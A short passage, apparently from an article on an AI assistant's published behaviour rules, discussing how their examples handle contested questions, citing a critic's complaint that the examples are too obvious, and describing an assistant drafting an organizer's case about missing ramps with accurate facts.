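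The examples in the rules mostly avoid such cases. In the 2025 version, the assistant condemns slavery and genocide, and agrees that tall people may play sports. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the 2026 version also have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult decisions. The organizer and the county would disagree about whether the missing ramps are an injustice or a budget problem. The assistant can write the organizer's case without settling that question, as long as the dates, the number of buses and the record of complaints are correct.
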